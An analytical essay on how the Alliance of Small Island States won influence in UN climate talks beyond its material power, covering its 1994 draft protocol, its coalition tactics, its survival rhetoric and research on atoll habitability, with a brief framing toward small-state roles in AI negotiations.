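# How small island states became the moral voice of climate negotiations, and who could play that part for AI

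## The small island states and how they came to bargain as one

Small island developing states (SIDS) are island and low-lying coastal countries that the United Nations groups together because they share small populations, few resources, remoteness, and exposure to storms and rising seas. The UN first recognised them as a group at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. On climate, most of them negotiate through the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), which was formed in 1990 and now has 39 members. AOSIS has won more in the UN climate talks than its members' wealth, population or emissions would predict, including a place for the 1.5 °C warming limit in the Paris Agreement of 2015. The small states that met in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados, in November 2026 are an obvious candidate to attempt something similar in negotiations over advanced artificial intelligence. Their chances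 depend a good deal on how the islands achieved this and how much they actually gained.

### The countries and the talks

The members differ more than the name suggests. The Maldives, Kiribati and Tuvalu consist entirely of low-lying atolls and have to worry about surviving as states. Belize and Cuba expect serious coastal damage but may be able to adapt. Papua New Guinea, Guyana and Suriname have large tropical forests, and Singapore is a rich city whose large harbour gives it an interest in shipping fuel. According to *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations* (Betzold, Castro and Weiler, 2012), the 39 members together account for less than 1% of the world's territory, and the same is true of its population, economic output and greenhouse gas emissions. The emissions figure is for 2005, but no member has become a large emitter since. A large emitter can bargain by offering to cut its emissions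 or threatening not to, but these states emit too little for this to give them leverage.

The talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty adopted in 1992 and in force since March 1994. It aims to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents dangerous human interference with the climate. The treaty set out principles and institutions but left most numerical commitments to later agreements. Its parties, which numbered 197 by 2019, meet every year as the Conference of the Parties (COP), which *Leading the Way* (Theys, 2021) describes as the Convention's main decision-making body. Smaller sessions, usually in Bonn, prepare for the annual meeting. The 2018 COP in Katowice drew more than 22,000 people, nearly 14,000 of them government officials, and much of its second week took place behind closed doors.

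Countries negotiate in groups because 197 of them negotiating separately could not finish a text. Most AOSIS members also belong to the G77 and China, the large coalition of developing countries, and many belong to smaller groups too, such as the Coalition for Rainforest Nations, which dates from 2005. A country may speak through one of its groups and then argue against that group later the same day.

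The parties have never formally adopted their rules of procedure because they cannot agree on what majority certain decisions should need. They decide by consensus instead, which means the chair declares a decision adopted when no party formally objects. Formally, this gives Tuvalu, with some ten thousand inhabitants, the same power to stop a text as China. An objection can hold up a conference for a night or a year, and one made in open session, before cameras, can embarrass governments that want to go home with an agreement. But it cannot place a duty on a country that does not want one. A large emitter can also object, weaken the wording until it requires nothing, or stay out of the resulting treaty. It 
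also loses less than an atoll state when a conference fails, so the islands can rarely risk carrying out a threat to block everything. The bloc's 39 members would hold a fifth of the votes under majority voting, but under consensus their combined weight is no more than that of a single objection. *Against all odds*, Floriánová's 2019 master's thesis on the bloc, draws on earlier research to make the same point that without votes of equal weight, outcomes tend to reflect each party's capacity to shape the process.

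### Three terms for influence

Structural power is influence that comes from material resources such as wealth, markets, arms or large emissions. The negotiation of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set the first binding emission limits, is a clear example. The chairman, the Argentine ambassador Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, proposed that the limits apply from 2006 to 2010. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000) records that the United States and Canada, among others, made it clear that they would not accept such an early period, and he moved the dates to 2008–2012. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) had wanted 2005. Its objection had the same formal weight, but the protocol was to limit only the emissions of industrialised countries. The islands could therefore have stayed out without changing the size of the cut, whereas the United States was the largest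 emitter in that group.

Moral authority is the influence a speaker has when others accept that they have a special right to be heard on a matter. For example, a factory fire survivor who testifies to a parliament about safety rules controls no votes or money, but because of what happened to her, the members give her a hearing they would not give a lobbyist.

A norm entrepreneur tries to persuade others to accept a new standard of conduct. Malta, a small island state that is not in AOSIS, did this in 1988 when it negotiated a UN General Assembly resolution that described climate change as a common concern of mankind. Once governments accept a description like this, a country's emissions are no longer only its own business, and other countries have grounds to complain about them. Norm entrepreneurs need not be weak or victims, but moral authority helps them, so writing about the islands often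 uses the terms "norm entrepreneur" and "moral authority" together.

Negotiation scholars use the term "structuralist paradox" for the puzzle that AOSIS presents, which is that the party with the most resources does not necessarily win. The rest of this account is mostly about what the islands used instead of resources.

### Building the bloc

The Maldives began the small island states' joint effort. In 1987 its president, Maumoon Abdul Gayoom, warned the Commonwealth heads of government and then the UN General Assembly about rising seas, and in 1989 his government invited other small states to a conference in the capital, Malé. *Climate Ideas as Drivers of Pacific Islands' Regional Politics and Cooperation*, published by E-International Relations, reports that the conference's declaration said the world's nations had "a moral obligation" to begin urgent international action to stabilise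 and then reduce greenhouse gases. The ministers who spoke there focused more on practical matters. Lincoln Myers of Trinidad and Tobago wanted small states to speak up in time for any international response to take their circumstances into account. Jack Hopa of Vanuatu urged industrial countries to recognise the problem and work out a plan of action with small countries. The Maldivian hosts talked about finding money and staff and seeking help from international agencies.

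A year later those same three countries, the Maldives, Vanuatu and Trinidad and Tobago, led 24 island states from every UN region in founding AOSIS. Baues and Wiese's *Alliance of Small Island States* places the founding at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva in 1990. Governments were about to start negotiating the Convention, and the islands had a joint position before most other groups did.

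AOSIS made an unusual choice in organising across regions. The UN normally divides committee places among five regional groups, and in each of them the island states are a minority beside much larger neighbours. AOSIS won a reserved seat for small island developing states on the Bureau, the small committee that steers the COP, where until then only the five regional groups had places. It later won island seats on the Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism (a Kyoto scheme for crediting emission-cutting projects in developing countries) and on the boards of the Adaptation Fund and the Green Climate Fund. Betzold and her co-authors note that these seats are hard fought. The seats may also be the most durable of the bloc's early gains, since they do not depend on sympathy for the islands in a given year.

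Pooling people mattered at least as much as pooling votes. At the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, the AOSIS countries present had 67 delegates, about two per country, at a conference where several meetings run at once. Two people could not follow adaptation, finance, emission targets and forestry in the same afternoon, but the 67 could cover them all if they shared notes. By Copenhagen in 2009 the total had grown to 638, though very unevenly. Papua New Guinea brought 82 people, while the smallest island delegation had five.

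The islands also brought in outsiders. Tuvalu's chief negotiator for many years was Ian Fry, an Australian-born former Greenpeace activist. Micronesia gave a place on its delegation to a representative of the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development, a legal organisation. Betzold and colleagues observe that the countries that did this tend to be the most active members of the bloc. A ministry with a handful of staff can also get scientific advice from non-governmental organisations at little cost. W. Jackson Davis, who studied the bloc early on, gave four reasons for its success: the support of the best available scientific evidence, the justness of its cause, its unity and the skill of its first chair, Vanuatu's ambassador Robert Van Lierop. Relying on outsiders leaves a small government open to the charge that its positions are really those of its advisers, and a country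 may lose its voice in the talks when one person retires.

Wilkinson and Gmeiner (2025) point out in *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight* that AOSIS has no fixed budget, permanent secretariat or formal charter. Members consult and agree on a position, which the country holding the chair submits on behalf of all. This keeps the bloc cheap to run and quick to act, and poor governments can belong without paying. But nobody can discipline a member that breaks with the group, so the common position holds for as long as each country judges that it gains more from the group than from a separate deal.

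### The 1994 draft protocol and what became of it

The first big test of the arrangement came in the autumn of 1994. Under the Convention, industrialised countries had promised only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. AOSIS wanted a binding protocol, which any COP could adopt under the Convention's rules if the secretariat had sent the text to all parties at least six months beforehand. The Berlin conference was due to open on 28 March 1995. Trinidad and Tobago's ambassador, Annette des Iles, signed the covering letter for the draft protocol on 20 September 1994, and the secretariat sent the text out the next day, a week before the deadline.

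The core of the draft, which the secretariat published in the UNFCCC's *Matters Relating to Commitments* (1994), is one sentence in Article 3. Each industrialised party listed in Annex I of the Convention would have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions to at least 20% below the 1990 level by 2005. The protocol's members would adopt targets for methane, nitrous oxide and fluorocarbons at their first meeting, and would review all the targets in light of the best available science within five years of the protocol's entry into force. Developing countries would take on no new commitments, though any of them could volunteer to do so.

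Very little of the draft was original, and AOSIS was proud of that. In its guide for delegates, AOSIS (1995) traced the 20% figure to a scientific and political conference in Toronto in June 1988, which had recommended a 20% cut from 1988 levels by 2005 as a first global goal. The guide listed later intergovernmental meetings that had supported the "Toronto Target", and a European Parliament resolution of September 1994 that called on the European Union and its member states to do the same. The stronger language on technology transfer came from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer. Much of the remaining wording came from the Convention, so a government that rejected the draft would have to reject phrases it had already signed.

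AOSIS proposed that, if every effort at consensus failed, members could amend the protocol by a two-thirds vote, rather than the three quarters the Convention requires. An amendment would still have bound only the countries that accepted it, but a single objector could not have blocked the adoption of stronger targets. The protocol would also have entered into force after only thirty ratifications. Developing countries could have met that threshold by themselves, but the treaty would then have been in force without obliging anyone to cut emissions.

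*Climate Change Convention COP-1 Highlights* (1995) reports that the speaker who presented the draft in Berlin called the 20% cut a small but necessary first step towards the 60–80% that scientists thought stabilisation would need. Germany had already responded with its own paper, the United Nations document *Elements for a Comprehensive Protocol to the FCCC*, in which it noted the islands' text "with interest" and then set out further elements that it preferred. The conference adopted the Berlin Mandate instead of the draft. The mandate declared the existing commitments "not adequate", opened negotiations on a protocol or another legal instrument with numerical limits for industrialised countries, and ruled out new commitments for developing ones. Those negotiations ended in Kyoto in December 1997.

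| | AOSIS draft, 1994 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of cut | At least 20% for each industrialised party | At least 5% for the group as a whole, with a separate figure for each party |
| Date | 2005 | 2008–2012, with "demonstrable progress" by 2005 |
| Baseline | 1990 | 1990 for most parties; 1995 allowed for three industrial gases |
| Gases | Carbon dioxide; separate targets for others to follow | Six gases counted together |
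| New commitments for developing countries | None | None |
| Entry into force | 30 ratifications | 55 ratifications, including industrialised parties with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because one covers only carbon dioxide and the other covers six gases, but the gap between them is clear. It widened late in the negotiations, when the overall cut ended up lower than the 6% in a late UNFCCC draft of the protocol. UNFCCC's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol* records that the final agreement set binding targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community.

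Depledge, who followed the negotiations in person and wrote their textual history for the climate secretariat, documents where the islands lost. They opposed the basket, which allows a country to make up for carbon dioxide with cheaper cuts in other gases. Japan at first sided with them, and the G77 and China opposed the basket until the third day of the Kyoto conference, when they said they were "looking positively" at it. The islands wanted one uniform percentage target, but the industrialised countries negotiated individual ones. The islands also wanted a target for a single early year, but the chairman concluded that no binding target for 2005 was obtainable and added the clause on demonstrable progress by that date to strengthen the later target. The islands did get their 1990 baseline and the exemption for developing countries, but the European Union, the United States, Japan and the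 G77 and China had also proposed 1990, and the entire developing world had demanded the exemption.

If influence is measured by comparing a party's text with the final text, AOSIS therefore gets little credit for Kyoto. A more generous reading seems at least partly right. The islands had put a complete draft treaty before the Berlin conference, on time and in acceptable legal language, and the conference accepted its two main premises, that the existing promises were too weak and that industrialised countries should take on numerical targets. It is hard to say how far the draft caused this, since Germany and the European institutions were already moving the same way. It is clearer that a bloc with two delegates per country had made itself one of the parties whose position everyone else had to know.

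### Borrowed power

The best-known explanation of how this happened comes from the political scientist Carola Betzold. In *Borrowing power to influence international negotiations* (2010), she assumes that the process and outcome of a negotiation depend largely on power, and argues that parties with little power of their own can draw on sources outside themselves. Her framework, which builds on work by William Zartman and Jeffrey Rubin, sorts their strategies into four kinds by where the power comes from. Floriánová describes the four in some detail, and the islands' record up to 1997 includes an example of each.

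Process-based strategies, which are forming coalitions, taking part everywhere, and moving first, draw power from the procedure. The 1994 draft is the obvious example, because the six-month rule applied to everybody and the islands were the ones with a text ready by the deadline.

Context-based strategies draw their power from norms the other side already claims to hold. In Berlin the islands' speaker said that their countries were being hit first and hardest by a change they were not responsible for. Hardly any government will publicly defend ruining a neighbour for its own convenience, so this kind of appeal obliges governments either to act or to explain why the case is different.

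Target-based strategies draw power from the stronger party by persuading it that what the weaker party wants is in its own interest. The same speaker warned that delay would mean larger and more difficult cuts later, and eventually a choice between "a ruined economy and a ruined climate". That argument is aimed at a finance minister in a large industrial country and does not concern islands.

Third-party strategies draw power from people who are not negotiating, such as campaign groups, experts and the press. Examples are the lawyer on Micronesia's delegation and Tuvalu's recruitment of a former Greenpeace activist.

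In practice one move usually combines several of these kinds. The 20% figure was a procedural proposal, an appeal to what governments had said in Toronto and afterwards, and the product of outside scientists. Floriánová, who applied the framework to the later negotiations on loss and damage (climate harm that emission cuts and adaptation have failed to prevent), found that AOSIS used all four kinds and concluded that one hardly works without the others. She also concluded that the resulting power does not carry over to other institutions or issues. Her evidence is thin in places, with only two interviews, both with people who worked for the islands, but that last conclusion is a serious warning to anyone who hopes to copy the method elsewhere.

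Some argue that weak states do best with soft tactics, meaning compromise, proposals and appeals to common interest, because their threats are not credible. Others reply that consensus gives every country a veto, and that a country whose existence is at stake can credibly use it. The period Betzold covers, 1990 to 1997, fits the first view better, since the islands proposed, drafted and persuaded during those years and did not walk out.

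Betzold concludes that AOSIS influenced the negotiations remarkably, much more than the distribution of power would predict. That prediction is close to zero for countries with less than 1% of the total on every measure of power, so a bloc can far exceed it and still lose on the size of the emissions cut, its deadline and the gases it covers. Betzold also counts gains made along the way, such as recognition by other negotiators, as influence. That is reasonable in a study of diplomacy, since recognition in one round is useful in the next, but a resident of Tuvalu might care more about how many tonnes of emissions were cut.

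### How well the bloc held together

All of this depended on 39 countries continuing to say the same thing as the agenda grew. In theory, a longer agenda could either divide a coalition or help hold it together. Members may find more topics on which their interests differ, but they can also trade support, with one country backing another on finance in return for help on shipping. Such trades are a standard explanation of how a coalition as mixed as the G77 has survived. Betzold and colleagues studied which effect was stronger in AOSIS between 1995 and 2011.

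The researchers collected all 176 written submissions that AOSIS or any of its members had made to the UNFCCC since 1995. They coded each by author and topic and counted keywords such as "adapt", "mitig" and "forest". They also used the interventions recorded in the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, an independent daily report on the talks, between December 2007 and December 2009, along with the lists of delegates at sixteen meetings and some interviews. They then compared three periods. They measured group activity as the share of all references to a subject in the islands' submissions that came from AOSIS as a body rather than from members writing alone or with other countries.

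| Period | Adaptation: share from AOSIS as a group | Emission cuts: share from AOSIS as a group |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 89% | 71% |
| 2001–2005 | 64% | 72% |
| 2006–2011 | 43% | 19% |

A fall in the group's share of submissions can mean that more members are arguing for the same positions, not that the coalition is splitting. Four members submitted their own views on emission cuts between 2001 and 2005, and 23 did between 2006 and 2011. When the researchers read the submissions, they found that the members mostly agreed on these two subjects. AOSIS asked developed countries for a cut of at least 40% by 2020, and most individual submissions repeated that figure, though the Maldives asked for 45%. Some members wrote to add technical detail, and some to try out an idea that the bloc later adopted.

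The method has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Governments usually write submissions when the secretariat asks for them, often on technical or deadlocked points, so the sample overrepresents difficult issues. The bulletin covers only open sessions. The researchers counted joint submissions by several members more than once, which makes members look somewhat more active on their own than they were. Public documents also do not show what the members said to one another in private, where a coalition without a charter does most of its work.

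The island states did disagree about forests, which were the subject of two negotiations. The first, on land use, covered how much of the carbon absorbed by their forests industrialised countries could count towards their targets, and which forestry projects in developing countries should earn credits that industrialised countries could buy. The second, known as REDD, covered rewarding developing countries for slowing deforestation, an idea that Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica had brought to the COP in Montreal in 2005. A country with large forests can earn income from credits, but an atoll has reason to worry about them, because every credit a rich country buys allows it to go on burning fuel at home. If the forest later burns down, or was never in danger, the atmosphere is worse off.

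Between 1998 and 2002 AOSIS made five group submissions on land use, all of them strict. Even then, the Dominican Republic was signing much more lenient proposals with its Latin American neighbours. From 2009 on AOSIS made no group submissions on land use, and it had never made one on REDD. Belize, Guyana, Papua New Guinea, Suriname, Vanuatu and several others broadly favoured selling forest credits on the carbon market. Tuvalu opposed this, even for pilot projects, and proposed a scheme without a market. In the open sessions of 2007–2009 AOSIS spoke as a group 76 times on emission cuts and compliance, but only once on REDD. Papua New Guinea spoke on REDD 18 times, Tuvalu 16 and Guyana 15. At Bonn in August 2009 Papua New Guinea and Tuvalu openly contradicted each other on how to account for land use.

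The islands disagreed on other matters too. Singapore wanted the UN's aviation and shipping agencies to take the lead on emissions from planes and ships, while Tuvalu and Micronesia wanted the Convention to guide any such rules. The Copenhagen conference of 2009 produced a short political accord that few of the islands liked. The Maldives, Barbados, the Marshall Islands and others were ready to build on it, but Tuvalu called it "a fundamentally flawed document". One AOSIS delegate told researchers that some members may have felt betrayed by those who associated themselves with the accord, and that the group had to move on.

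Betzold and colleagues judge that the alliance remained tightly coordinated despite this. The evidence supports this for emission cuts and adaptation, but not for forests. The bloc seems to have survived by avoiding subjects its members could not agree on. That is a workable rule for a coalition without a charter, but it left AOSIS with no voice of its own on forests, one of the larger climate negotiations of those years. Members also learned to use their differences. A Samoan delegate explained that low-lying atoll states such as Tuvalu are more vulnerable than his own country, and that the best Samoa could do for Tuvalu was to give it space, "because people will listen more to Tuvalu than to us".

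## Making national survival the argument

People listened more to Tuvalu than to Samoa because Tuvaluans could say that their country might cease to exist. AOSIS built its case in the climate talks on that possibility. It argues that the islands did little to cause the harm, that they suffer it first, that they may lose their countries to it, and that other countries can prevent it. It concludes that those other countries have a duty to act soon.

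### Gayoom's speech of 1987

President Gayoom of the Maldives put forward all four premises in his 1987 speech to the UN General Assembly, which the Maldives President's Office has published in full. Part of his evidence was the flooding his country had suffered that year. From 10 to 12 April, unusually high waves struck the islands at high tide. They flooded a quarter of the urban land in Malé, the capital, washed away 30% of the land the country had reclaimed from the sea in the previous seven years, and badly damaged its only international airport. Smaller floods followed in June and September.

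Gayoom told the assembly that scientists predicted sea level could rise about a metre within a century. He said a two-metre rise would virtually submerge all 1,190 islands of the Maldives, and "that would be the death of a nation". Even with a one-metre rise, he warned, a storm surge might be fatal to the country. "We did not contribute to the impending catastrophe to our nation," he said, adding that the Maldives could not save itself alone. He argued that the world's nations together had the money and technology, and lacked only the commitment to use them.

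The speech was more cautious than many later ones. Gayoom described the waves only as possible indicators of global change, which was wise, since one bad year cannot show a trend. He named no emission target and asked for little beyond an international commitment and help with research. He also argued that the Maldives was a natural wonder that the world might preserve for scientific study. That argument would apply equally to uninhabited islands, and it never became central to the islands' case.

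### What each premise adds

By claiming that they did little to cause climate change, island states can present the harm they suffer as a wrong rather than a misfortune. A country hit by an earthquake can ask others for help, but one that floods because others burned coal can say it is owed something. RNZ's *'We must unite'* (2024) reports that Palau's vice-president, Uduch Sengebau Senior, cited the islands' tiny share of emissions at the General Assembly that year. Opponents can answer that many poor mainland countries could say the same, and that innocence is harder to claim for some AOSIS members, such as Trinidad and Tobago, which exports natural gas.

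Island leaders making this claim also have to say who is responsible, and they have not always given the same answer. Gayoom blamed "industrial progress in the developed world". In *Remarks by His Excellency Surangel S. Whipps Jr*, Palau's president instead called on the G20 countries, which he held responsible for 80% of carbon emissions (Whipps, 2023). His answer better describes where emissions now come from. But the G20 includes China, India, Brazil and Indonesia, developing countries whose support the islands usually want, and India can reply that its emissions per person are low.

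Because the islanders are hit first, they can speak as witnesses. They can describe a flooded school or a salty well where a scientist can offer only a forecast, and they can warn other coastal countries to expect the same. PINA's *Palau's President urges international collaboration on climate change at UNGA* (2024) reports a speech in which Whipps combined this argument with the claim of innocence, saying that the countries that had done least to change the climate were suffering the worst of it.

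The difficulty with this argument is that if governments ranked countries only by the number of people at risk, the islands would come well down the list. Gayoom himself cited an estimate that rising seas could displace up to 25 million people in Bangladesh. The Maldives then had 195,000 inhabitants. In September 2026 Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, told the UN that the sea could cover 12–18% of his country's coastal areas by the end of the century and affect the livelihoods of tens of millions, according to ABC News' *In their words* (2026).

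The islands argue that they could lose their entire country. Bangladesh will still exist after losing part of its coast, and its people can at least try to move inland, which Tuvaluans cannot do. The threat of losing a country is also hard to price. If the islands claimed only for damaged roads and crops, a large emitter could compare the bill with the cost of cutting emissions and decide to pay, but no sum obviously compensates a people for the end of their country. Opponents can attack the argument in three ways. The threat applies fully only to the atoll states, a minority of AOSIS. The physical forecast may be wrong. And a state might continue in law without its land, as the legal article *Three Reconstructions of 'Effectiveness'* argues and the islands themselves now insist.

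The islands' argument is a reason to cut emissions only if others can prevent the loss. Otherwise it is a reason for grief and perhaps for compensation. Each emitter can object that its own cuts would make no measurable difference to the sea around Tuvalu. That is true of most countries, so the argument has to rest on what they can do together, which is also why the islands needed a treaty. The claim that the loss can be prevented has also become weaker over time. Borenstein and Delgado (2026), in *'We're not giving up'*, write that scientists and the UN now concede that the world will pass 1.5 °C in the next year or two. AOSIS's chief negotiator, Anna Rasmussen, replied that "each fraction of a degree" raises the risk of irreversible sea-level rise. That is a good reply, but she claims only that others can still limit the harm, whereas Gayoom said it was not too late to save the Maldives.

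This argument will not persuade a government that does not accept the science. Donald Trump, the US president, repeatedly calls climate change a hoax, and anyone who believes him can agree with every moral principle in the argument and still reject its conclusion.

The islands later added a fifth claim, that governments had promised to act. In *Small Islands Developing States*, a master's thesis, Shams Hakimi (2021) sorted the arguments in AOSIS statements to the UN between 2007 and 2017 into three themes: those who caused the damage should take responsibility for it, a shared problem needs collective action, and governments should keep their commitments. Shams Hakimi concluded that all the arguments had a moral foundation, though anyone who analyses them using theories of climate justice is likely to find one. The more useful finding is the theme of commitments, which Gayoom could hardly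 have raised in 1987 because the Convention did not yet exist. It is also easier to prove that a government made a promise than to prove its share of the blame or a forecast for 2100.

### From the death of a nation to "not giving up"

Island leaders have kept the same premises for almost forty years, but their wording has changed a good deal. Before the Kyoto conference of 1997, the Maldives' deputy environment minister, Abdullahi Majeed, defended the AOSIS demand for a 20% emission cut by saying, "This is a matter of life and death for us." The Los Angeles Times' *Maldives Faces Global Warming 'Goliath'* set his remark beside the scientific forecast of the time, a sea-level rise of 6 inches to 3 feet by 2100. Gayoom had spoken of survival to get the subject onto the agenda, and Majeed was now using it to support a particular number and date.

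In 2009 the Maldivian speaker at the General Assembly urged leaders to reach an ambitious agreement in Copenhagen. Failing to do so, according to a United Nations summary of his speech, would be "to sign the death warrant for the 300,000 Maldivians". Gayoom had described the sea as a threat to the country, whereas this line blames political leaders for the deaths of individual Maldivians. It is more accusing than Gayoom's version and less accurate, since individuals could presumably leave before the water reached them. In 2021 President Ibrahim Mohamed Solih told the assembly that the difference between 1.5 and 2 degrees was "a death sentence for the Maldives" (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2021). That ties the country's survival to half a degree of warming, a far more exact scientific claim than anything in the 1987 speech.

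Palau's recent speeches rely more on things their speakers have seen. In 2023 Whipps told the assembly about a remote southern island where he used to fish with his father. When he went back with his own children, it had shrunk by two-thirds, and turtles were laying half their eggs where the tide would reach them. In September 2026 he told Borenstein and Delgado what seems to be the same story, this time naming Helen Island and describing the burial grounds that the sea had taken. The loss of ancestors' graves brings the story closer to the idea of a nation's death. "For us, it's devastating," he said, but he added, "It doesn't mean we should give up."

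That second sentence is typical of 2026. Earlier the same month, AOSIS's *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026), issued while Palau held the chair, appealed mainly to what governments had already accepted: the Paris Agreement and the legal obligations that the International Court of Justice had recognised. At the General Assembly, Tuvalu's prime minister, Feleti Teo, called climate change his country's "single greatest existential threat" but also said that "Tuvalu's nationhood is not negotiable". The leaders still describe a mortal danger, but they now insist more firmly than Gayoom did that their nations will survive it.

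### Are the islands disappearing?

At a climate summit in Peru, Enele Sopoaga, then prime minister of Tuvalu, asked delegates, "Will we survive? Or will we disappear under the sea?" National Geographic (2015) quoted him and answered, "Not necessarily," citing research by Paul Kench, a New Zealand coastal geomorphologist who had found that many reef islands were growing as the sea rose.

In 2018 Kench and his colleagues Ford and Owen published measurements of all 101 islands in Tuvalu. They compared aerial photographs from 1971 and 1984 with recent satellite images and traced each island's vegetation line, which shifts less from week to week than the edge of a beach. They measured how far that line had moved along 19,403 transects, one for every ten metres of shore. By 2014 Tuvalu had gained 73.5 hectares, or 2.9% of its land area. Seventy-three islands had grown and 28 had shrunk, including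 an islet of 0.08 hectares that had disappeared. Over the same period the local sea level had risen by about 15 centimetres, at twice the global average rate.

This happens because reef islands are piles of sand, gravel and broken coral, and waves keep rebuilding them with new material from the reef. Cyclone Bebe, for example, dumped a mass of rubble on the reef at Funafuti in 1972, and over the following decades the sea worked it into the shores of the eastern islands. Nobody had reclaimed land on a large scale in the period, so the growth was natural. Kench and his colleagues concluded that loss of land was unlikely to force people out of Tuvalu in the coming century. They were less sure about a high-emission future, in which the sea would rise almost twice as fast as it had in their study.

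Erosion was most common on the smallest islands. Helen Island is a small sand islet, so it can lose two-thirds of its land while larger islands hardly change. The loss Whipps describes is real, but it is a poor guide to what will happen to Palau as a whole, where most people live on much higher ground.

The Tuvalu result soon entered politics. ABC Fact Check's *Is the Pacific island nation of Tuvalu growing, and not sinking* examined how the Australian politician Craig Kelly had used it, and recorded Sopoaga's complaint that the research had ignored whether anyone could live on the new land. Sopoaga was right that the study had not measured this, though the researchers had acknowledged in the paper that habitability also depends on other things, such as water and food.

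Storlazzi, Gingerich and colleagues (2018), in *Most atolls will be uninhabitable by the mid-21st century*, studied how higher seas would affect groundwater on atoll islands. Rain that soaks into an atoll island forms a thin layer, called a freshwater lens, that floats on the heavier salt water below. The researchers worked on Roi-Namur, an island in the Marshall Islands that stands on average two metres above the sea. In March 2014, while their instruments were in place, offshore waves of more than six metres coincided with a spring tide, flooded the northern part of the island and made the groundwater beneath it salty. The team used its measurements to calibrate a computer model of waves crossing the reef, and well data from a 2008 flood to calibrate a model of the groundwater. It then ran both models with higher sea levels.

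When the researchers modelled sea-level rise without waves, the island's groundwater stayed drinkable even with the sea 1.6 metres higher than today. When they included waves, a rise of 0.4 metres was enough to make it undrinkable, because the sea then washed over part of the island every year. Gingerich explained in USGS's *Many low-lying atoll islands will be uninhabitable by mid-21st century* that the rain cannot flush out the salt before the next year's storms bring more. Storlazzi and colleagues then extended the result to most of the world's atolls.

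| Scenario | Most atolls lose drinkable groundwater | The sea floods most of the remaining atolls every year |
|---|---|---|
| Medium emissions | By the 2060s | After the 2110s |
| High emissions | By the 2040s | 2070s |
| High emissions and ice-sheet collapse | By the 2030s | 2060s |

The right-hand column is for islands that can get their water elsewhere, for example from rain tanks or desalination plants. For them the medium scenario puts the date after the end of this century, so "uninhabitable by the mid-21st century" overstates the results. Applying the results to other atolls also assumes that Roi-Namur is typical, and the researchers themselves expect islands behind wide, shallow reefs with plenty of coral to last longer. The models keep the island's shape fixed. *Reef islands have continually adjusted to environmental change*, published in 2023, criticises flood modelling in general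 for this, but accepts that floods will become more frequent and will probably make groundwater saltier.

More recent work supports the forecast of more frequent flooding, though not the timetable for leaving. On 1 July 2022 a distant swell reached the Maldives at a spring high tide and flooded 20 islands, much as Gayoom had described 35 years before. *Numerical modelling of the 1 July 2022 flooding event, Southwest Huvadhoo Atoll*, a 2025 study, used measurements from one of the flooded islands and estimated that a flood of this size now comes about once in 25 years. By 2050 rising seas could bring one every few years. A town can recover from such a flood once in a generation. Recovering every few years would be far harder and very expensive for a small government, but it would not mean that the town was permanently under water.

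Land area and habitability are therefore different measures, and they can move in opposite directions. A storm wave that throws sand and coral onto an island makes it larger but also carries salt into the wells. The two 2018 studies also cover different amounts of sea-level rise. Tuvalu's islands grew during a rise of 15 centimetres, while the groundwater on Roi-Namur failed in the model at 40 centimetres. New land may also appear where few people can use it. Half of Tuvalu's population lives on Fogafale, an island of about 1.6 square kilometres, and customary land rights make it difficult for them to move to the larger and more stable islands.

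The evidence supports a narrower claim than the speeches make. Many atolls will probably become much harder and more expensive to live on within decades, and how soon depends heavily on emissions and on what their governments can afford to build. The evidence does not show that Tuvalu is now shrinking, or that any inhabited atoll country will be gone by a known date.

### Objections to the drowning story

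Some of the sharpest critics of the "drowning island" image accept the climate science completely. The geographer Carol Farbotko gave their complaint a name in her 2010 article *Wishful sinking*, arguing that some environmentalists treated Tuvalu as a laboratory where the rest of the world could watch for proof of climate change. In that story, the islands help the cause most by disappearing, and their people have little role except as refugees. Images of officials speaking knee-deep in the sea can encourage this view, even when islanders stage them.

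The Pacific Climate Warriors, a network of young island campaigners, made a similar objection. Their slogan is "We are not drowning. We are fighting." In 2014 they took traditional canoes to the Australian port of Newcastle and blocked coal ships. They accepted that the sea threatened their homes but objected to being seen as people waiting for rescue.

But outsiders did not invent the story. Gayoom spoke of the death of a nation more than twenty years before Farbotko's article, and Sopoaga asked "Will we survive?" four years after it. The objection applies more to people who use the image without asking the islanders it depicts.

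A more practical worry is that talk of doom harms the islands themselves, because few people will pay for a port or a hospital in a country they expect to vanish. The geographers Jon Barnett and Neil Adger warned as early as 2003 that expectations of disaster could themselves endanger atoll countries. The Maldives is still a famous luxury honeymoon destination, although its presidents have told the UN for decades that it might drown. That is weak evidence against the worry, because a hotel owner may need only twenty good years, while a water system or a family's decision to stay depends on a longer future. The worry is plausible, but the effect on investment has not been well measured.

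Two island leaders have described despair among young people. When reporters asked Joyelle Clarke, environment minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, in September 2026 what breaching 1.5 °C meant, she answered, "Death," and said she was watching a generation lose hope. Whipps said that some young people in Palau no longer want to have children. His government has good reason to be careful about what it tells the young, because nearly half of Palau's population has left since 1994. He discussed that loss in 2023 mainly as an economic problem. Neither leader blamed the islands' own speeches for the despair, and the floods alone may explain it.

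Predictions of certain loss can also weaken a people's claim to stay. If donors believe that an island cannot be saved, they may pay for resettlement rather than sea walls and water tanks. Kench and his colleagues complained that the "rhetoric of loss" had crowded out serious planning for life on the atolls, including moves from crowded islands to more stable ones. A state that says it will disappear might also lead others to question its rights to the surrounding sea.

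The islands have responded by arguing that rising seas may cover their territory without ending their statehood, a position AOSIS leaders set out in a declaration in 2024. In March 2026 Tuvalu's ambassador, Tapugao Falefou, spoke of an existential threat to atoll nations and also asked governments to safeguard their statehood (Permanent Mission of Tuvalu to the UN, *Tuvalu's Statement at the First Informal Consultation on the Sea-Level Rise Declaration*, 2026). The two are consistent if the threat is to the homeland and the life people lead there. But the phrase "the death of a nation" loses some of its force when the nation's lawyers maintain that rising seas cannot end its statehood.

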